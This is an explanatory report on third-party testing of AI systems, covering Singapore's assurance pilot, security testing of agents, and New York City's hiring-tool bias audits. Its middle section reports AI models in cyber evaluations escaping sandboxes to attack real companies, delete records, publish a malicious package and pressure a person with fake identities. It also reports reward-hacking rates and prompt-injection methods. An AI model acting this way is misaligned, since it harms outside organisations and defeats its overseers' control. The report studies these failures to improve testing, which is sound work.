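PRISM Eval, from Paris, used a program that writes hostile prompts and refines them based on the replies. It sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and manipulation. A model scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The main metric was the average number of steps needed for a successful attack.

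No industry standard sets how many steps are enough for a public chatbot. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with the bare language models on its leaderboard, but the comparison was imperfect because AskMax also has filters and a document search. The airport judged the results against its own expectations.

Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated ordinary customers in about 100 conversations on each topic. To find invented facts, its judge split every reply into separate claims and searched the airport's knowledge base for support for each. Other judges flagged toxic language and unjustified refusals. The team adjusted the judges in three or four rounds until their decisions matched the airport's criteria, and people then checked a sample.

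The pilot's main report lists the metric for refusals as the share of refused requests that AskMax should have answered. This figure can mislead because it can be high even when a chatbot rarely refuses legitimate requests. If a chatbot receives 1,000 requests and refuses 20, ten of which it should have answered, the metric is 50%, but the chatbot refused only about 1% of legitimate requests. An airport needs the second figure to know how often its chatbot wrongly turns customers away.

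A simulation needs about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching at least one instance of a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In an essay for the AI Verify Foundation, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough, but the chance with that many is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 conversations on a topic, it is about 1%.

### An anti-money-laundering assistant

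Tookitaki sells software that helps financial companies investigate suspicious transactions. Its assistant, FinMate, summarises each alert and answers investigators' questions. A wrong amount or missing warning sign in a summary could lead an investigator to the wrong decision. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro used two metrics to measure this risk. Precision is the share of facts in a summary that are correct, and recall is the share of facts in the alert that the summary reports correctly.

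If an alert contains ten key facts and the summary gives nine, of which eight are correct, precision is 8/9, or 89%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. Inventing a fact lowers precision, and leaving one out lowers recall. A bank that looked only at precision might prefer short summaries that omit awkward details.

Tookitaki had no client data to share, so Resaro used synthetic alerts whose correct facts it knew. It tested 400 summaries: 200 of English alerts of different sizes, 100 of Mandarin alerts, and 100 of alerts it had corrupted with typing errors, missing values and impossible entries such as negative ages. It also put 300 questions to the chatbot, including requests that FinMate should refuse, such as those for another customer's personal information. The work took about 150 staff hours and cost roughly 290 Singapore dollars in computing. Synthetic alerts make scoring easier, but they may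 be tidier than real bank alerts or contain different kinds of errors.

Neither company published a score. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* says the testing helped to confirm that FinMate's controls were "airtight", but 300 questions, only some of them attempts at misuse, cannot establish that.

### Testing a model and testing a system

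Developers usually compare models by giving them the same benchmark questions, but *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the prompts, document search and filters around a model also significantly affect an application's safety. Resaro found that the same model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on the prompt and the subject. The firm gives no figures, but the result makes sense because a model is less likely to guess when it receives the right document and an instruction to use nothing else.

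The same behaviour can be acceptable in one application and not in another, so a model's benchmark score is not enough to determine whether its error rate is low enough. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 2% of its summaries. At a staff help desk, where employees can look up the original, the mistakes waste some time. In the hospital, where nobody checks the summaries, they could give one patient in 50 the wrong date for a cancer examination.

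The pilot's rule was to test whole applications, but one pair of company and tester largely tested the model. The company, a wealth management firm, had an assistant that searches its internal documents for investment information. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025) acknowledges that, for privacy reasons, the tester LatticeFlow AI could not analyse the company's prompts or documents and used its own data instead. The bias tests, for instance, came from public benchmarks and did not directly reflect the assistant's intended use. LatticeFlow AI also had to correct many public benchmarks before using them.

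To locate faults, the same pair asked questions first with only a few relevant documents in the database and then with the full collection. If the answers get worse in the second round, the search is the likely cause.

Unique makes an investment research assistant for banks, and had the assistant's search tested separately from its answers. One of the metrics was mean reciprocal rank. Each search scores 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and the metric is the average score over all questions. The AI Verify Foundation's case study on Unique says the tests showed where poor search results led to poor answers, and that the company then changed its search and prompts. It also says that having only about 200 samples limited the statistical significance of the results.

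The Singapore AI Safety Institute drew on this experience in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). It advises testers to use the system as its users do, with the same filters, memory and tools, in an environment that cannot affect live services. When a system does badly, it advises them to test the system's components and read its logs. If an assistant reveals a customer's address, for example, the leak may have started when it called a tool or when it wrote the reply, and the two faults need different repairs.

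The institute suggests setting pass marks by first listing failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fixing and retesting the system until none remain. For everything else, testers can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar systems, although a system that improves on a poor previous version may still not be good enough.

### Whether the applications improved

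The pilot's main report and the case studies of the hospital, the airport, FinMate and the wealth manager give no failure rate for any application. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025), on a hiring tool, also gives none, although the deployer and tester had set a numerical limit for bias in advance.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison involved NCS, a technology company whose AI assistant rewrites Java programs. Its tester, Parasoft, used a conventional tool that scans code for known weaknesses, and counted the problems before and after the rewriting. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI-refactored Code* (2025), the results improved when NCS put the scanner's findings into the assistant's prompts. The counts are not public, and the same scanner was used both to guide the rewriting and to measure the results. Because the scanner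 never ran the programs, it could not detect whether the rewritten code still worked as intended.

At the airport, PRISM Eval planned a baseline test, a round of improvements and a follow-up test, but the AI Verify Foundation published no comparison of the two tests. The airport's two testers examined mostly different risks with different methods, so neither repeated the other's work. Pilot participants asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system, but the main report describes no trial of this. Small samples would also have made improvement hard to measure. With 100 independent conversations per version, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to about 7%, and would often miss a smaller fall.

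Confidentiality probably helped the organisers recruit companies, since those with embarrassing results had little to fear. But it also means that customers cannot tell from the list of participants whether a company's application did well. The companies volunteered, chose which application to submit and decided which risks to test, while the testers had services to sell. The pilot is good evidence that an outside firm can test a live application in a few weeks at modest cost, and that finding test data is the main obstacle. It cannot show how often such applications fail, or whether outside testing makes them fail less often.

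### The starter kit, the sandbox and agents

IMDA used the pilot's lessons in a starter kit, a set of voluntary testing guidelines that it released for consultation in 2025. The kit initially covered hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. On 7 July 2025, IMDA and the foundation launched a continuing programme to match deployers with testers. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the programme as an attempt to inform standards and build a market for AI assurance.

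AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 cases for 2026. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and NCS all returned, but with different projects and testers. The hospital's new case is a chatbot that gives doctors clinical guidance, so it does not show whether the earlier colonoscopy application improved.

Agents are more prominent in the new cases. Only three applications in the original pilot used a language model to direct an agent's steps, whereas the 2026 list includes agents for financial accounting and hiring. Singapore AISI advises testers to measure both the outcome and how the agent reached it. If an agent must follow a fixed workflow, testers can check whether it called the right tools in the right order. An agent with more freedom could reach the goal by another route and unfairly fail that test, so testers should check milestones and the final state, such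 as whether a file now has the correct contents.

They should also compare an agent's actions with its report of them. The institute lists reliably analysing long logs and comparing results from different systems among the unsolved problems.

### Frameworks that also examine the organisation

The Singapore pilot excluded procedures, but many failures begin with them, for example when nobody is responsible for updating a policy document. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, covers both procedures and results. It uses "audit" for a check on a system's results, usually after deployment and often to look for breaches. Assurance, as the paper uses the term, also examines how people designed, built and introduced the system. It can start at any stage and aims to improve the system.

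Their framework consists of four documents. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life. An interview guide helps an outside assessor find out whether those people did it. The assessor then rates both the process and results such as data and experiments against a maturity matrix, which describes good practice. The fourth document is a template for a report with recommendations.

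The team tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. A test like those in Singapore might measure how accurately the housing tool ranks applicants. The Carnegie Mellon assessor would also ask whether the agency had good reason to build the tool, and consider the staff who use it and the people it affects.

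Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, and reported early evidence that the framework is usable and can find problems specific to a system. But the researchers who designed the framework also ran both trials, and the experts gave opinions on it without using it on a system. The paper defines effectiveness as a causal link between using the framework and its intended effects, such as diagnosing problems. Two trials with no comparison group cannot establish such a link. The researchers also did not test the premise that better processes lead to better systems, which they treat as widely accepted.

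The UK government's framework is for public bodies that test their own systems. A network of government testers developed it after a workshop in March 2025 and published a trial version that June, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025). It contains 11 principles, a list of qualities to examine (such as fairness and robustness), and guidance for each phase from planning to monitoring. In the framework, "testing" means work on the whole system and "evaluation" means work on the model. The Singapore institute does not make this distinction, so a department that hires an outside firm should specify which of the two it is buying.

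Teams choose from a set of test modules according to the type of system, its use and its risk. A simple internal tool therefore needs less work than a chatbot like the experimental GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public from more than 700,000 pages of government information. The announcement includes no test results from GOV.UK Chat or any other system. A team in a hurry could rate its own project as low-risk to reduce testing, unless someone outside the project has to approve the choice.

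## Security testing of AI agents, and the tests that reached real systems

Security was listed as a risk to test for only three of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot, although companies have tested the security of ordinary software for decades. They usually use penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems with the client's permission.

Before testing starts, the client and the testers agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, by what methods, on which dates, and whom to phone if something breaks. The agreement also protects the testers, since breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. They attack either an isolated copy or live systems that the client has authorised them to test. Suppose they find that a customer who logs in to the shop's website can open another customer's order. They record how to reproduce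 the fault and how serious it is, and a developer adds a check that the order belongs to the person asking. When the testers repeat the request, it fails every time, and the shop can add it to its regression tests.

### What changes when the system is an AI agent

The developer's check works because well-written software keeps commands separate from data. The program stores whatever a customer types in the name box as a name. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any document it opens as one stream of tokens, with no firm barrier between the instructions and the rest. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines the indirect form, in which the attacker's text is in something the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. The person using the agent may be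 honest and never see that text.

Red teams do much of their work by hand, but OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI built the model because existing methods did not scale and its latest models scored so high on common robustness tests that the results were no longer very informative.

Fixes are also weaker, because they make an attack succeed less often without ruling it out. The shop can reword the prompt or filter incoming text, and its supplier can train the model on examples of attacks, though more examples do not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

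A single retest is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked. If an attack succeeded in 1% of tries before the fix, one retest has a 99% chance of failing even if the fix did nothing. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 300 consecutive failed attempts to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. A new model or prompt can invalidate that result, which is a good reason for certificates to require retesting every quarter.

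An agent may also act outside the agreed scope. A human tester who is unsure whether a server belongs to the client can phone and ask. An agent may know the scope only from its prompt, and it can reach anything its tools and network connection allow.

### An attack that works 1% of the time

Let p be an attack's chance of success on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

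1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a fix reduces the success rate to 0.1%, the chance in 100 tries falls to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%. A program can send 1,000 messages in minutes unless the shop limits how many it accepts.

A 99% pass rate may be good enough for ordinary refund questions, because each error affects one customer and the shop can usually correct it. But an attacker needs only one success, and if it exposes every customer's address, the earlier failed attempts do not reduce the damage.

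An average success rate also doesn't show which attacks succeed. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 wordings and 1% of the attempts succeed. Every wording might work 1% of the time, or ten might always work and the other 990 never. In the second case, repeating one wording 100 times is usually pointless, but an attacker who finds one of the ten can use it at will. The shop can also block those ten once it identifies them. Testers should therefore report the average, how often the best attack works, and the chance of success within a stated number of tries.

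Public contests have low success rates but still produce many successful attacks. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests the security of AI models, ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 3.4% of the attempts, or 62,000, succeeded. In a contest in November 2026, listed on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Either most participants gave up early or skill matters a great deal, so a red team's failure to break in is as much evidence about the team as about the system.

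In that contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, an attacker would have a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000.

### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS give testers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of the most important security risks, which testers can use to decide what to try. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models. That list also includes leaks of sensitive information, flaws in suppliers' components and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. A separate OWASP list for agents covers risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools and corrupted memory.

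MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups the attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal, such as getting access or stealing data) and technique (how the attacker achieves it), and includes real cases and countermeasures.

The shop's testers could use the OWASP lists to write tests for every risk that applies to the refund assistant. They could use ATLAS to plan an attack in several stages, and label their findings with its names so that another firm can compare results. Neither source sets a pass mark or a number of attempts, so a supplier that reports testing its agent against the OWASP list may have sent ten prompts or ten thousand. ATLAS also focuses on attackers, but an agent can do serious damage when nobody is attacking it.

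### Seven runs that reached real organisations

Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can attack computers, to learn how strong their safeguards should be. In these tests, the model tries to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called a flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of the test environments.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September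 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

In all four cases, Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's environments had left the internet open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms, neither of which knew about the open connection. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

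Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs the model failed to reach the simulated target, attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model deleted records. In all four runs the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

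Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of software for the Python programming language. The model spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

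An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it had identified the company as real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found that case only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The three incidents in the first review came from six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That would count as a 99.996% pass rate on a quality report, a very high score that doesn't reflect the harm to three organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The risk per run may have been much higher for runs with an open connection, because many of the runs may never have had one.

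### How Anthropic's judgement changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test). On this view, Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. The main evidence was Claude's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on that reasoning.

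Its researchers had meanwhile shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning about 1% of the time. The researchers also restarted the run from various points with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real system made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not significantly change its actions. It gave up its original route to PyPI only after a flat statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

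A reminder of the scope worked well for a short time. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% after it had taken three more turns. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on because it has already started. For testers, this means that a boundary stated once at the top of a prompt may have little effect in runs as long as these, which lasted 10 to 34 hours.

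Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in biased ways to justify continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task even when it could do harm. It found no attempt to hide anything, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was also less optimistic than it had been in July. The research model had seemed to set a good example by stopping, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

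Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have weaknesses. Language models graded many of the results, and an edited record differs from the original situation. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, although it replaced a mild verdict with a harsher one, which a company protecting its reputation would have had little reason to do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and records.

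### The same problem at other organisations

In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's service during a test run by Irregular. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let the model onto the internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Several developers had relied on Irregular for testing, so its mistakes could affect all of them. Ortutay adds that in the same week AISI reported that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had carried out potentially harmful activity aimed at real people and organisations. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

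McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that these are containment failures that familiar security practice can deal with. That fits Anthropic's incidents, which Anthropic says would not have happened in a sealed environment. It fits AISI's case less well, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI took actions that nobody had authorised. One agent created fake identities online to pressure a person into approving malicious code. When a test needs the internet, the tester depends partly on the agent staying within scope. In OpenAI's case, the models started in a sealed environment and broke out of it.

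### Changes to test practice

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and has since resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Testers run the exercise in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
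- They first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and to stop and report if it succeeds.
- They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and puts limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
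- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model goes outside.

The rule on wording is easy to follow and directly addresses what went wrong. An instruction still applies when someone misconfigures the network, whereas a claim about the network becomes false, and the model then has to work out what else in the prompt is untrue. Most of the other rules restore parts of an ordinary penetration test, such as a written scope and someone to call.

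Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But one set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks network traffic is harder to mislead in this way.

Anthropic has also added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside its scope. It admits that its earlier pre-release tests had never combined such an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. It is uncertain how far these rates apply outside a simulation, because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings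 were simulated.

### Comparing models by how often they cheat

Anthropic suspects that the incidents were related to reward hacking, a form of cheating in which a model can earn a reward during training by fooling the scoring program. Reward hacking also matters to companies that use agents, because an agent told to make a failing test pass may delete the test.

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to publish comparisons of such behaviour. It has 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. The reward-hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had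 to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer can rely on the large differences between models. A model that cheats in half its runs is a poor choice for unsupervised work if one that cheats in 4% can do the same job. Small differences are less reliable. The test ran 25 scenarios five times each, so 0.8% is one run out of 125. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is barely above that range and is also uncertain, so these figures do not establish that Opus 5.5 cheats less.

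The ranking of developers also depends on the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% to 14.1% for five older models in cybersecurity exercises, where Anthropic's two models had lower rates than OpenAI's three. The difference in ranking may come from the tasks or from newer training. A buyer should check the results for the exact version it plans to use rather than rely on the developer's name.

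The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* study found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. It also found that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88% without lowering the task success rate. A company may therefore reduce cheating as much by closing obvious loopholes in its own systems as by switching models.

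Cheating is also hard to count, because detection usually depends on human inspection or model judges, both of which can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. NIST says its figures on cheating show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. There is no sign that this has helped Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly on indirect prompt injection. Faisal reports a 94.3% attack success rate over 15 attempts, which probably means that at least one of the 15 worked in 94.3% of cases. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17%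 per attempt would produce that figure.

Google's newest models were among the strongest on that benchmark, but they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The refund assistant reads messages and receipts from strangers, so the shop should look at the prompt-injection results first, then attack the assistant while its own prompts, tools and refund limits are in place.

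## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires an outside audit for some hiring software, whereas the companies in Singapore's pilot volunteered for outside testing and most security testing of AI agents is voluntary. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city also prescribes what the auditor must calculate. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), call it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

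Bias here means different results for applicants of different sexes, races or ethnicities. The audit does not have to test whether the software picks good workers, so a tool that chose applicants at random could do very well on it.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give applicants a score, ranking or recommendation, if the output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DCWP's 2023 rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

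An employer that gives a CV-scoring tool 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, an interview 35% and a written test 25% must have the tool audited. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the tool and 40% for the interview, the tool no longer needs an audit, although the software is the same and the employer may well hire the same people.

Employers decide whether their own tools are covered, and nobody has to approve that decision. Wright and colleagues point out that a person who applies to two companies using identical software may be protected by an audit at one but not the other.

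The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, a company needs no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. If that software mostly invites men, the audit of a later screening tool will not reveal it.

Suppliers of hiring software have no duties under the law. They may commission an audit and share it with their clients, but the employer remains responsible. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or supplier. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

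### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in *Auditing the Audits*, their 2025 study of the published reports. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

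That figure is also the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for US employers. Federal agencies have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The rule does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. In the example, chance alone could explain the difference, since the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied, and 50% of the men and 41% of the women were selected, the ratio would be 0.82. That would satisfy the rule, although chance could hardly explain a gap of 900 people.

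The auditor must calculate the ratios for two sex categories, seven race and ethnicity categories, and the 14 combinations of these, such as Asian women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the people in the data.

Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This comparison can miss a disparity at the employer's cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 5% / 15%, or 0.33.

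### Publication without a pass mark

Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites, including its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, and all the rates and ratios. They must also state when they began using the tool. Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

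The law sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rule includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The example also shows that ratios from small samples are unstable, since only three of its 12 Asian women scored above the median, and the ratio would have doubled to 0.67 if three more of them had done so.

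An employer that uses a tool without a valid audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with poor audit results may choose to risk a fine rather than publish evidence that a claimant could use.

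### Applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose that in the example of 100 men and 100 women, the tool also rejected 20 people whose sex the employer had not recorded. If they were counted, the women's ratio would depend on how many of them were women.

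| The 20 rejected applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Ten men and ten women | 45% | 36% | 0.80 |
| All men | 42% | 40% | 0.96 |

The auditor cannot settle the matter by guessing people's sex from their names, because DCWP does not allow inferred data in these audits. A range is possible, however. If x people are missing, and a group has s selected applicants out of n, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that the group's true selection rate lies between

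s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the missing people belonged to the group and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if they all belonged to the group and the tool selected them. For the women in the example, these limits are 40/120 and 60/120. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the employer lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several it lacked this information for most applicants. Where the number of applicants with missing data was known, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, since these applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to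 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by reporting the selection rate of people with missing data, which the law does not require. In the example, that rate is zero, compared with 45% for everyone else, a difference that would justify an investigation.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

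The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs were not covered. Others may have sent notices by email, put the report somewhere hard to find, or still been looking for an auditor. Some may have had an audit done but not published the results. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they cannot calculate how many employers failed to comply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

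The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues write that the students found 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. This may mean that the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or that employers with low ratios decided the law did not apply to them.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits over a longer period, from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

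In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above that level, because each report contains many ratios. About 15 of the 386 ratios were low, or roughly one per report on average.

A single low ratio is also weak evidence that a tool is biased. Suppose a tool gives 14 groups of 100 applicants each the same 50% chance of selection. Because each group is compared with the group with the highest selection rate, at least one ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance alone more than nine times in ten. Chance has less effect in audits of many thousands of people, except on the smallest groups. A sensible auditor would therefore report a margin of error with each ratio and check whether the same group has a low ratio year after year.

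The quality of the audits was a larger problem. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although employers must publish that date. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

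About 16% of the reports relied on test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real applicants. DCWP requires only an explanation of where such data came from. One audit used scores from a random number generator and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither can show how the tool treats real applicants.

Most of the other audits used records of real applicants, but the rule lets an auditor pool records from several employers. Suppose one company's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. Other companies using the same tool select a combined 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, so the first company can publish a ratio of 0.95.

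Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the supplier HireVue. The reports seemed likely to come from the same analyses. The rule permits companies to share results, but a reader could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the report.

Pooling different types of job can hide differences in the same way. A Stanford study found that hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

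### The Comptroller's check on the city

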